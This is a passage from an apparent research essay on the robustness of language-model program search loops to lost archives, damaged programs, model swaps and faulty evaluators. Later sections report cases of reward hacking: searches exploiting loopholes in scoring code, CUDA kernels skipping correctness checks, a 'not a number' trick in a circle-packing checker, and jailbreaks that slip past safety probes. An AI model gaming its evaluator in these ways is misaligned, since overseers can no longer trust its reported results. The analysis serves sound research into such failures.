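For language models, the lowest chance *ε* may be extremely small in practice, because repeated edits tend to return to the same few programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make 300 successive edits to short programs that control an agent on a grid, and accepted every valid edit, whatever its quality. In 71% of 150 such chains, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced fewer than 100 different programs. 87% of the chains contained fewer than 20 different program structures, which ignore details such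 as left or right. Random mutation, starting from the same programs, produced about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain.

Small changes in the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number of structures also varied by model, from as few as one for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, though each model had only one chain per prompt.

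A chain that settles into alternating between two programs looks like a system with an attractor, even though it has no evaluator. Gurkan and colleagues leave the basins of these attractors to future work, so we don't know whether different starting programs lead to the same attractor. Their small special-purpose language may also encourage repetition more than Python would. If the pattern carries over, a loop that loses its archive could have trouble returning to the same kind of program within its budget. Selection might help by putting less typical programs in the prompt, but the study didn't include selection, so it didn't test this.

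### Independent sampling has little to lose

In independent sampling, the prompt never changes, so the run accumulates only a set of programs, the best of which goes to the user. If every program is lost and each new response reaches the target with probability *q*, the probability of recovery within *B* responses is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴮ, regardless of which programs were lost.

Suppose someone plans to draw 1,000 programs but loses the first 500. The best of the remaining 500 carries an average of 9.8 bits of selection, one bit less than the 10.8 for the full run. By contrast, if the loop that selects the best of ten children in each of 100 generations has to start again after generation 50, its ceiling on selection falls from 202 bits to 101.

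An invented task shows what this means for recovery. Suppose a hard target requires 60 separate improvements. Each proposal in the loop has a one-in-20 chance of adding the next improvement, and the selection step keeps every gain. A fresh response has the same one-in-20 chance of containing each of the 60 improvements, independently of the others. One fresh response in 200 would meet the easy target. Each method makes 2,000 proposals, and the last column shows the results when it loses all its programs after the first 1,000.

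| Method and target | Success if undisturbed | Success after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, easy target | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Independent sampling, hard target | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Search loop, hard target | over 99.9% | about 9% |

The loss hardly affects independent sampling, but on the hard target this is only because independent sampling had no chance to begin with. The loss does hurt the loop, the only method that can reach the hard target, because the loop had accumulated about 50 improvements in the program that was lost. A method with more bits of selection can therefore be less robust.

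Keeping a second copy of the archive on another disk would make the loop more robust without changing how many bits selection supplies, because the loop could continue from where it was if the first copy were lost. Independent sampling is also vulnerable to some disturbances. An error in its fixed prompt affects every later response, and a weaker model or a broken evaluator harms it as directly as it harms a loop.

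The sequential method of Gideoni and colleagues falls between these cases because it restarts after every 200 programs. Deleting everything therefore loses at most the progress made over 200 programs, plus the best result from before the last restart.

Methods with little state are also easier to test. Gideoni and colleagues repeatedly resampled programs from their existing runs to estimate how likely each simple method was to match ShinkaEvolve at various budgets. With independent sampling, the same kind of record would be enough to calculate recovery after data loss, because the draws are interchangeable. For a loop, an experimenter has to do new runs from the disturbed state. Less dependence between programs also saves time when many processors are available. Both simple methods needed one to three hours per mathematical problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

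### Is the definition sound?

The review under Flint's essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. A system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance still tends toward the target, by the definition of a basin, and the definition guarantees nothing about a system pushed outside. On this view, an optimizing system is what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, as Flint largely acknowledges.

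Krakovna and Kumar make the clause unnecessary in another way, by including future disturbances in the starting state, such as a glider already on course to hit the pattern. A larger set of starting states then covers more disturbances, and no outside intervention is needed.

The objection seems right for a single change to the state when time is unlimited. With a limited budget, however, the timing and frequency of disturbances matter. In the invented task, the loop has a 9% chance of reaching the hard target in any 1,000 proposals that start from nothing. If someone deletes its programs every 1,000 proposals, it will probably succeed after enough attempts. If someone deletes them every 500 proposals, it will almost never succeed, although each deletion leaves it in the same state. A basin defined only over programs would not capture this difference. We would have to add the remaining budget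 and the deletion schedule to the state, which is in effect what Krakovna and Kumar's method does.

It is harder to define what it means for the target set to be smaller than the basin. Krakovna and Kumar leave size undefined after considering several options, including the number of states and the length of the shortest description of the set. Counting states gives strange results. Suppose a search loop clears 1,000 bits of scratch memory at the start of each cycle. The memory could begin in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so the basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large while the target set stays the same size. By this count the system has gained 1,000 bits of optimization, but it is no better at finding programs.

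We could instead weight the states by a base distribution, but size would then depend on the distribution we chose, just as optimization power does. The definition based on basins therefore needs a baseline only when we measure how much smaller the target set is than the basin.

The target set also need not lie inside the set of states from which people start. A circle-packing run begins with an archive that contains one program scoring 0.9598, and no such archive is in the target set for 2.6358, so a basin made up of only these starting archives would share no states with the target set. If the loop only has to reach the target, every target state also belongs to the basin, because it reaches the target in zero steps. If the loop has to stay there, some target states may fall outside the basin. For example, a loop that keeps only the newest child can replace a record-setting program with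 a worse one in the next cycle.

Some optimization produces no intermediate solutions to disturb. A program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve has no running estimate to overwrite, and a language model might write an excellent program in its first response. An experimenter could still change a line halfway through that response and let the model continue, to see whether the rest of the code compensates. This would test the proposer's own robustness, which a test on the archive can't measure.

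Very simple systems can also be very robust. A loop that ignored the model and overwrote its archive with the published 26-circle packing in every cycle would recover from any damage to the archive in one step, even though it never searched. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers seeking a formal definition, accepts that simple systems with attractors count as optimizers but treats them as a boring kind. In program search, then, a high recovery probability is not evidence of search unless we also know where the recovered program came from.

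### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan's essay *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) criticizes definitions that call a system an optimizer if some quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with a random one in its place. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle. Flint excludes the cap because its basin and target set are the same. If someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

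An archive that never discards its best program is like a bottle cap in that it only retains what is already there. Its best score can't fall, even with the proposer switched off. The rising curve of best scores that search papers usually show therefore reflects both optimization and retention. Deleting the best program is one way to tell them apart, because the archive can't produce a replacement on its own.

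Whether the cap is excluded should depend on its behavior, not on where someone draws the basin. We could make the basin larger than the target set by including water outside the bottle. An ordinary cap would then fail to qualify because the outside water never returns, while a one-way cap that let molecules in but not out would pass. A reply to Filan's essay describes a hypothetical superintelligent bottle cap that can manufacture whatever it needs to stay on the bottle. It differs from an ordinary cap in that it can withstand more circumstances, including hostile ones. This comparison makes optimization a matter of degree, as recovery probabilities do.

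Filan's other example is his liver. He couldn't earn money without it, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that it often makes no sense to ask which organ is doing the optimizing. Similarly, a search loop would gain no bits of selection without its power supply, but nobody would credit the power supply with discovering the program. The loss from removing a component shows that the loop needs it, but not that the component contributed knowledge about good programs.

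In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the reverse case. Someone plays Go and tries to win, unaware that a master stands behind them, ready to take over if they play badly or disappear. Removing the player would improve their side's chances, even though the player was trying to win. Something similar could happen in a search that sends every request to an expensive model when a cheap one fails. Removing the cheap model may raise the final score even if the cheap model's proposals had been helping. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent, because the player responds to changes on the board in ways that lead to a win.

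Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could recognize an optimizer from its source code without running it. In a later review of his bottle-cap essay, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had found one. In a search loop, anyone who reads the selection step can see that it ranks programs by score, but the proposer's weights are much harder to interpret this way.

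## Recovery from damaged programs, lost archives and replaced models

A search loop keeps writing new programs, so it can replace one that someone damages or deletes. It can't restore its original language model, but it may still reach the target with a different one. Recovery always requires evaluations, and the number needed depends mainly on how much useful code is left after the damage.

### Broken programs

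In an ordinary search, the proposer often writes a child program that doesn't run. The selection step rejects it, the parent stays in the archive, and the search loses one proposal.

Some systems try to repair the child program first. When a model in the repeated-edit experiment by Gurkan and colleagues wrote an invalid program, it was shown the program and the reason for the failure, then given up to five more attempts. If those also failed, a second model took over. No chain ran out of attempts. If only 35% of responses were valid and the attempts were independent, all six would fail about 7.5% of the time. These retries use tokens but no evaluations, because the check covers only syntax, permitted commands and types.

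If someone plants a bug in a stored program, the loop can pick another parent. If there is no other parent, the proposer must repair the damaged one. Repairing simple bugs probably takes little compute, since the small model that Lehman and colleagues tested in 2022 could already fix five bugs in one edit.

The damage is worse if a stored program changes while its recorded score stays the same. Suppose a disk error corrupts the top-ranked packing program, which scored 2.6358. A loop that scores each program only once would still rank it first, keep using it as a parent and return it to the user at the end. Rerunning the stored programs would reveal the error, which would take one evaluation per program.

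Many changes to a program do no damage. Software researchers use the term mutational robustness for the share of random edits that leave a program's behavior unchanged. This share can be high for uninteresting reasons. In the 1,000-character version of the circle grid, Python ignores the 933 characters after the # sign, so about 93% of random one-character replacements have no effect on what the program does.

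It is harder to say how often a language model's edits leave a program's behavior intact. A tie with the parent's score is a rough sign that an edit did. The models that Yuan and colleagues trained on the native reward mostly produced ties on the traveling salesman problem, but that reward had made ties the safe choice. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides records that could support a broader count. They cover over 10,000 edits from 121 runs of four search systems, with the code and scores of parents and children.

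### When one error costs as much as a new start

Edits that don't affect the score can make recovery slower. Doerr, Doerr and Neumann (2019), in *Fast Re-Optimization via Structural Diversity*, proved this for a simple search over strings of *n* bits. The score, LeadingOnes, counts the correct bits before the first wrong one. If the target is ten ones, the string 1101111111 scores 2, although only one bit is wrong.

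The search keeps one string of *n* bits. At each step it flips each bit with probability 1/*n* and accepts the new string unless its score is lower. As long as the third bit is wrong, the later bits don't affect the score, so the search accepts any change to them. After *n* such changes, each later bit that was correct has about a 43% chance of being wrong. By the time the search corrects the third bit, many of the later bits may need correcting too.

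Doerr and colleagues show that from any string scoring at most *n*/2, even one with a single wrong bit, the search needs more than *n*²/16 evaluations with a probability that does not vanish as *n* grows. Starting from a random string also takes on the order of *n*² evaluations, so a nearly perfect start gives no significant advantage.

Their remedy is to keep the original string and, for each distance up to γ bits from it, the best string found so far. Half the time the search edits the best string overall, and otherwise it picks one of the others at random. Suppose the target differs from the original string in δ bits. If γ is at least δ − 1, their Theorem 1 limits the expected number of evaluations *T* to

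$$E[T]\le \min\{\,2e(\gamma+1)\delta n,\; 2en^2\,\}.$$

With 10,000 bits, one error and γ = 1, recovery takes at most about 109,000 evaluations on average. Without the stored strings, the search has a substantial chance of needing more than 6.25 million.

The theorem assumes the LeadingOnes score, independent bit flips, and a user who knows that something has changed and supplies the old string. The protection is already lost for some starting strings when the target is γ + 2 bits away, and they again need on the order of *n*² evaluations.

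When an early line of a program crashes, the later lines no longer affect the score, somewhat as in LeadingOnes. A language model can read those lines, and in many systems the error message too, so it may be less likely to scramble that code. An archive can serve the same purpose as the stored strings if it holds an older version of the program.

Recovery is harder if the disturbance never stops. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) analyzes the same simple search when the weight of each bit changes at every step but the best string is always all ones. In one version, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reshuffled at each step. If the search flips fewer than about 1.59 bits per step on average, it reaches the target in a time proportional to *n* log *n*. Above that rate the time grows exponentially, and at three flips per step progress stalls with about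 73% of the bits correct. Larger edits therefore make this search less robust, but the threshold doesn't carry over to language models, because their edits aren't independent random flips.

### Poor starting programs

A loop recovers from a poor starting program by replacing it piece by piece, which can take only a few successful edits. In runs of 100 iterations, Pelleriti and colleagues traced each final program back to the start and found a median of six edits on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. The search used most of its iterations on branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On the mathematical tasks, the typical run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through, so each successful edit took very roughly 12 iterations.

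The loop may have more trouble replacing the design of a large starting program. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On competitive programming, where the starting programs were much larger, the length hardly changed. The loop may have refined these programs without replacing their basic design, in which case a poor design would persist. Length is only indirect evidence, because a complete rewrite can be as long as the original. The large differences between starting programs in the mobile-network study also suggest that a loop with a small budget doesn't fully make up for a poor starting program.

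### Losing part or all of the archive

Most archives routinely lose programs because they have limited space. When ThetaEvolve's archive is full, it ranks its programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. Wang and colleagues gave it room for 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve, and found that a larger archive improved the final results as the search used more compute. ThetaEvolve writes 512 programs per step, so an archive of 70 could keep at most 14% of one batch. The benefit of a larger archive suggests that lower-ranked programs are useful later, but comparing archive sizes doesn't show how a search recovers from a sudden loss.

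After a sudden loss, the loop continues from whatever is left. Pelleriti and colleagues came close to testing the loss of a top program. They took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a model the exact prompt from each one ten more times. The new responses almost always ran but almost never reproduced the original program, and their median score was 76% of the original's.

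Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 76% figure is weak support for this, because the parent in the prompt may already have scored higher than that. In circle packing, 76% of the record would be about 2.0, well below the plain grid. Results also varied by case. One circle-packing prompt reproduced the original score almost exactly, while half the programs from another failed evaluation. Counting the responses that match or beat the lost program would measure recovery. The parent and the rest of the prompt were also still available, which they might not be after a real loss.

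The search loop restores some deleted code without intervention. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to a program repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five iterations before. One run repeatedly removed and restored the same cooling rate, 0.99992. The 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower. This repetition wastes effort in an undisturbed run, but if a disturbance deletes code, it could help the loop rebuild what it lost.

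If the whole archive is lost, the loop must restart from the starting program. A mathematical run of 100 iterations that loses its archive at iteration 60 has 40 left, well short of the about 75 that a typical run needs to find its best program.

### Why FunSearch empties its weaker islands

FunSearch deliberately deletes part of its archive when it clears the weaker half of its islands and reseeds them with the best programs from the others. The best program overall is always on a surviving island, so a reset can't lose it.

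The resets help because an island can get stuck. If all its programs descend from one mediocre idea, nearly every prompt will contain that idea. Emptying the island removes the idea, and the budget goes to a more promising program. Since the islands develop separately after a reset, two copies of the same program can lead to different improvements.

FunSearch chooses the surviving island to copy from at random, which slows the spread of any one program. Suppose a reset empties five of ten islands, and one of the five survivors holds a new record program. Each emptied island has a one-in-five chance of receiving that program, so the reset makes one new copy on average, and none 33% of the time. If every emptied island received the record program, six of the ten islands would immediately build on the same idea. Even with random copying, all islands may eventually descend from one.

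FunSearch's progress after its resets shows that it can recover from losing its weaker islands, which is much easier than recovering from the loss of its best program. Running FunSearch without resets, on the same budget, would show how much they help. The resets happen at fixed intervals, so they can empty an island that was still improving.

*irace-evo* (2025) criticizes FunSearch and several later systems for lacking systematic ways to detect and recover from premature convergence, in which a search settles on a mediocre solution too early. The criticism is fair about detection, but FunSearch's resets are a way to recover. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that responds to stagnation. It generates more candidates per round on an island that has stopped improving, and fewer on one that is improving steadily.

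### Rugged landscapes and premature convergence

How easily a loop finds another good program depends on the fitness landscape, a map of which programs can be changed into which others and how well each one scores. On a smooth landscape, small improvements lead to the best program, but a rugged one has many local optima, which are programs that no small change improves.

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mapped the programs from searches of up to 2,000 evaluations on six tasks, and compared six language models on the traveling salesman problem. It found rugged landscapes with many local optima of similar quality, especially on routing and packing problems, and no funnel, meaning that good programs did not lead toward a single best region. On such a landscape, a loop that lost a good program could probably find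 another of similar quality, but a near-record program would give it little help in reaching the record.

The chances of recovery also differ by task. On most of the routing and packing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. On a task to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best, because even small changes to a formula often changed its accuracy greatly. On a task about driving a car up a hill, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and almost none scored in between. A loop that lost its best program on this task would probably recover either completely or hardly at all.

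The maps contain only the steps that the searches took, so they may leave out other links between programs. Liu and colleagues describe the landscapes as poorly connected, with an average of 2.2 to 4.8 links per program, depending on the model. But if every new program is linked to one parent, the average is just under two on any landscape. A program that looks like a local optimum may also have better children that the model never wrote.

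Tuning programs afterward gives better evidence that loops stop too early. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard statistical method and 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the run's final result. On one geometry problem, the run ended at 0.521, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. These runs had missed improvements that were easy to reach, but we can't tell from this whether a restart would have found them.

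Liu and colleagues suggest combining local search with random restarts, though they did not test this. Gideoni and colleagues' sequential method restarts every ten generations and did well against ShinkaEvolve, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the restarts.

Ordinary run records could settle the question. Let *F*(*B*) be the share of runs that reach the target within *B* evaluations. A run that has failed so far will succeed in its next *B* evaluations with probability

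$$\frac{F(2B)-F(B)}{1-F(B)},$$

while a fresh start succeeds with probability *F*(*B*). Suppose that 30 of 100 runs reach the target in their first 500 evaluations and seven more do so in the next 500 (invented numbers). Continuing a failed run then has a 10% chance of success and restarting has a 30% chance, so the runs are converging prematurely. Continuing would be the better choice only if more than 21 of the 70 remaining runs succeeded.

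### A different model halfway through a run

The archive stores programs as text, so a new model can continue where the old one stopped. Replacing the model loses only what it learned from training during the search. Many systems, including AlphaEvolve, already switch between models from one proposal to the next. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally also used cheaper ones, perhaps because different models suggest different approaches.

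A permanent switch to a weaker model is a larger disturbance. On an autocorrelation inequality, a problem from mathematical analysis, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. If the same ratio held after a switch, 500 remaining calls would achieve about as much as 250 calls to the original model. The cheap model cost a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token, so a user with time to spare could extend the run. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

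These comparisons used one model for the whole run. After a switch, the weaker model would inherit programs that it might not have produced on its own. Good parent programs could make its work easier, or the code could be too sophisticated for it to improve. Researchers could start by using the software from Pelleriti and colleagues to give both models the same saved prompts.

Switching models could also help a stuck search. In the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, the models that explored little did so under nearly every prompt, and models explored more with reasoning than without it. Replacing a repetitive model with a more exploratory one might therefore help more than rewording the prompt, but the experiment did not deliberately switch models within a chain.

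### Deleting the best programs as an experiment

No published experiment seems to have deleted the best programs from a running search, emptied its whole archive, corrupted a stored program, or permanently replaced the model halfway through. Deleting the best programs would be a good first experiment because it is simple and directly measures recovery probability.

The task could be to pack 26 circles into a 1 by 1.1 rectangle, which guards against memorized solutions. An experimenter would run many searches for 500 evaluations, save their complete states, and continue three copies of each for another 500. One copy would stay undisturbed. The second would lose the best tenth of its programs, along with any others that already reach the target. The third would lose the same number of programs, chosen at random.

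Deleting only the single best program would be too weak a test, since the runner-up is often nearly identical. The experimenter would also have to remove the deleted programs from saved prompts, agent conversations and any separate record of the best construction. The first 500 evaluations of the original searches show how often a fresh start succeeds with the same budget, so this comparison needs no extra runs. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

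| Condition | Share of runs that reach the target |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60% |
| Random programs deleted | 57% |
| Best programs deleted | 45% |
| Fresh start | 15% |

The undisturbed runs beat a fresh start by 45 percentage points. The runs without their best programs still beat it by 30 points, so two-thirds of the 45-point advantage came from the programs left in the archive.

Detecting a difference between 60% and 45% with 80% reliability takes about 170 runs per condition, assuming the runs are independent. The whole experiment would need about 340,000 evaluations. ShinkaEvolve cost roughly 2.5 to 4 cents per program in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, so the experiment would cost between $8,500 and $13,600 at that rate. Choosing a task on which cheap models succeed fairly often could reduce the cost.

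If the runs without their best programs succeeded less often than fresh starts, the remaining programs would be hindering the search, and deleting them too would help the loop recover.

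## Noisy, exploitable and changed evaluators

A search loop recovers from most disturbances by scoring new programs and keeping the better ones. It can't correct its evaluator this way, because the evaluator's scores are the loop's only evidence of which programs are better. Similarly, a thermostat turns the heat back up after someone opens a window, but if its thermometer reads two degrees too high, the room stays two degrees too cold.

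In practice, the evaluator defines the loop's target set. If the evaluator's scores change, the loop moves toward different programs, and no later cycle reverses the change. Scores can be wrong by chance or because of a loophole in the scoring code, and people also change them to give the loop a new objective.

### The best of many noisy scores

Some evaluators give the same program a different score on each test, for example because the program calls a language model or trains a neural network from random starting weights. Suppose 50 programs all have a true accuracy of 30%, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 50 scores is 2.25 standard deviations too high, so the winner appears to be about 35% accurate, but its expected score on a second test is still 30%.

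The same luck inflates the bit count. The best of 50 draws scores 6.5 bits on average, but each draw here is a program plus one noisy test, so those bits measure only how lucky the winning test was. All 50 programs have the same true accuracy, so the winner scores zero bits when they are ranked by true accuracy.

Real programs differ in quality, so only part of the bit count is due to luck. If noise and true quality are both normally distributed with the same spread, the best of 1,000 programs has 10.8 bits of selection by measured score but only about 7 by true quality. On a second test, its lead over the typical program would on average be half as large.

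Luck distorts the search more when the loop tests each program only once. With the 50 equal programs, the record is about 5 points too high, and a new program that is truly 3 points better has about an 18% chance of beating it on its first test. The lucky program keeps its high rank and continues to serve as a parent. A graph of the best score so far would also rise without any real progress, by about 3.4 points after 10 tests, 5 after 50 and 7.2 after 1,000.

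### Searching for scaffolds with 90 test answers

Gideoni and colleagues showed how much this matters in an experiment on scaffolds, programs that combine several language-model calls to answer a question. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The searches scored each scaffold on three attempts at every 2024 question, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

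Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling, which evaluated 50 scaffolds, with ShinkaEvolve, which evaluated about 60, and an older system called ADAS, which ran up to 90 evaluations. They also tested majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

All three searches lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while majority voting lost only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the drop in majority voting. Every search ended up below majority voting on them.

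Luck could explain most of the remaining gap. For majority voting on the 2025 questions, Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 answers per question. With three answers, the standard deviation would then be about 2.2 points, as in the example above, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score 5 points too high. This estimate is rough because real scaffolds differ in quality and some are noisier than majority voting.

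A scaffold could also do well on the 2024 questions because it suits those particular questions. To check for luck alone, the researchers retested the winning scaffolds on the same questions, with ten answers each. The accuracies fell, so luck had inflated the original scores. In the new tests, the scaffolds from independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were equally likely to win, although independent sampling had originally appeared to be the best of the three searches.

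Testing every scaffold more thoroughly would be expensive, because one evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade instead, in which every scaffold gets a short test and only the most promising get a longer one. For example, 50 scaffolds could each answer every question three times, and the top ten could then answer every question ten more times. This takes half as many answers as testing all 50 ten times. If the scaffolds were equally good and only the second test counted, the winner's score would be about 1.9 points too high instead of 5.

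Gideoni and colleagues also changed the search to pick the scaffold most likely to beat all the others when each runs once, because a scaffold with a higher average score can still lose most comparisons. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, at 20.8%, but loses to the first in 90% of comparisons. Someone who can run a program many times and check the results might still prefer the second scaffold.

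With the evaluator improved by the cascade and the new selection rule, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all those from the earlier searches. It did about as well as majority voting with ten answers, a simple method that requires no search.

### Evolving probes for Gemini

Noise also affected a much larger search, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and these were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard design called an attention probe and had it write and test about 2,500 variations. Each variation's score was a weighted average of its error rates on validation data.

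The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. In the final comparison, which weighted false alarms most heavily, the attention probe had an error of 3.53% and the evolved probe 2.53%. But Kramár and colleagues had expected a larger gain, given how far the validation error fell. They believe a large early drop in validation error came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting weights happen to suit the scoring formula. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each design several times.

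They measured the effect of luck separately by training each type of probe from 100 random starting points and choosing the one with the lowest validation error. That choice amounts to about 7.5 bits of selection on validation error, but it lowered test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the simplest probe design to the best lowered test error by 3.9 points.

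Noise only partly explains the disappointing test results, since the test prompts deliberately came from different sources than the validation prompts. The search's score also didn't count jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, or false alarms on very long prompts. The evolved probe missed 11.3% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe, and its false alarms on long prompts rose from zero to 1.7%. But it missed fewer attacks than the attention probe on another set of jailbreaks, which hid attacks inside stories.

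The same team found a loophole when they used AlphaEvolve to write better jailbreaks for testing the probes. Some programs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, so these programs scored well. The team fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

### Loopholes in scoring code

Unlike noise, a loophole doesn't average out. Testing the program again gives the same wrong score.

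Georgiev and colleagues ran into a loophole on the first problem they tried. They were looking for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. The estimate can be far off if the function changes sharply between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. The team would now restrict the search to step functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked on similar problems.

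A second loophole came from a mistake in geometry. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain when a given share of all possible pairs are linked. Each program returned 100 networks, and each network gave one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. The search placed its points to exploit this and reached a smaller area than the proven optimum.

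Georgiev and colleagues fixed the evaluator by replacing the straight lines with limits that follow from each point. Adding links can't reduce the minimum number of triangles, and the curve's slope on this graph can't exceed 3. The new evaluator counts only the area that these limits allow, and the search converged to the correct curve when it used this evaluator.

Both loopholes were easy to notice because mathematicians had already proved limits that the scores exceeded. On an open problem, an unexpected result may instead reveal a mistake in the researchers' reasoning. In one case, they believed they knew exactly which constants make an inequality about polynomials true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to rule out the others. It ruled out fewer than they expected, and they then realized that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved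 two inequalities that they had conjectured from the results.

Some of their evaluators blocked likely loopholes in advance. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Bunching corners together could make the distances look nearly equal, so the evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side. Another task required infinitely long cylinders to touch each other. The search could exploit rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required them to touch inside a cube with sides of length 100.

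More precise arithmetic can also close a loophole, but it takes longer. For the uncertainty inequality, the team compared a fast evaluator that rounds numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions. A loop could use the fast version for most candidates and the exact one for any program that sets a record.

### Sakana AI's graphics-processor code

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses a language model and evolutionary search to speed up code for Nvidia graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels, small programs that run on these processors, were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. As Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401*, a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a memory error in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let them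 avoid the check for correct results.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI confirmed the problem. Outside tests had also failed to reproduce the claimed speedups. The loop couldn't have detected the error because it scored the faulty kernels as excellent.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised set of tests for such code, lists similar tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds correct results from an earlier calculation. Such a kernel is extremely fast, so selection strongly favors it. The evaluator can prevent this by overwriting that memory before each test. Other programs define a kernel but never call it, or call existing library functions instead of defining one. The lab made its tests more robust and added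 guidance for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

Testing programs on tasks that play no part in selection can reveal unknown loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of agent runs on kernels and other algorithms. Kramár and colleagues likewise recommend starting with a small run, checking it on separate measures, and investigating any gap before starting a larger run. These measures have to stay out of selection, because a loop that selects programs by them can exploit their errors too.

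### Real bits in the wrong ordering

The overlap check for circle packing has a loophole that affects the bit count. Gideoni and colleagues reproduce the check from AlphaEvolve's validation script. It rejects a packing if the distance between two centers is less than the sum of the circles' radii, or if a circle crosses a wall. But any less-than or greater-than comparison with the special value "not a number" is false. If a program returns this value for every center, the check finds no overlap and no crossed wall, whatever the radii are. With radii of 1,000, the 26 circles would score 26,000.

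This loophole follows from the published code, but nothing suggests that a search has used it, since reported scores stay near 2.636. Other parts of an evaluator may also reject such values. Suppose, however, that an evaluator lacks any further check and the proposer writes a program of this kind once in a million responses (an invented rate). The program then carries about 20 bits of optimization power:

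$$-\log_2 P\big(s_{\text{eval}}(y)\ge 26{,}000\big)\approx 20,$$

where *y* is a random draw from the proposer and *s*<sub>eval</sub> is the evaluator's score. The 20 bits are real, because the proposer rarely writes such a program. But by the intended ordering, in which every illegal packing ranks at the bottom, all programs do at least as well, so the tail probability is 1 and the count is zero.

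In less extreme cases, the two orderings partly agree. A kernel that skips the correctness check might also contain a real improvement. To separate the improvement from the exploit, an experimenter would have to rescore the model's programs with the corrected evaluator and recalculate the winner's tail probability.

More selection makes exploits more likely. If the proposer exploits a loophole once in 100,000 responses, a search with 1,000 independent responses has a 1% chance of finding it, while a search with a million is almost certain to. An evaluator that works well in a small test may therefore fail in a long run. Once the search finds the exploit, the faulty program also becomes a parent, and its descendants fill the archive. In FunSearch, the resets would copy it to other islands.

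The loop's robustness is then harmful, because if someone deletes the faulty programs but leaves the loophole open, the loop is likely to find another exploit, just as it would replace a deleted good program. If they fix the evaluator and rescore the archive, the faulty programs drop to the bottom and the loop continues from the remaining ones. How much progress is lost depends on how many legitimate programs the exploits had already pushed out of the archive.

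### Giving the loop a new objective

People can deliberately redirect a search by replacing its evaluator. To pack circles into a 1 by 1.1 rectangle instead of a square, they only have to change the wall check and the task description. But the archive still contains programs and scores for the old task.

The old scores are not comparable with the new ones, so the system has to retest the stored programs. Retesting a full ThetaEvolve archive takes 10,000 evaluations, about as many as 20 steps of the search.

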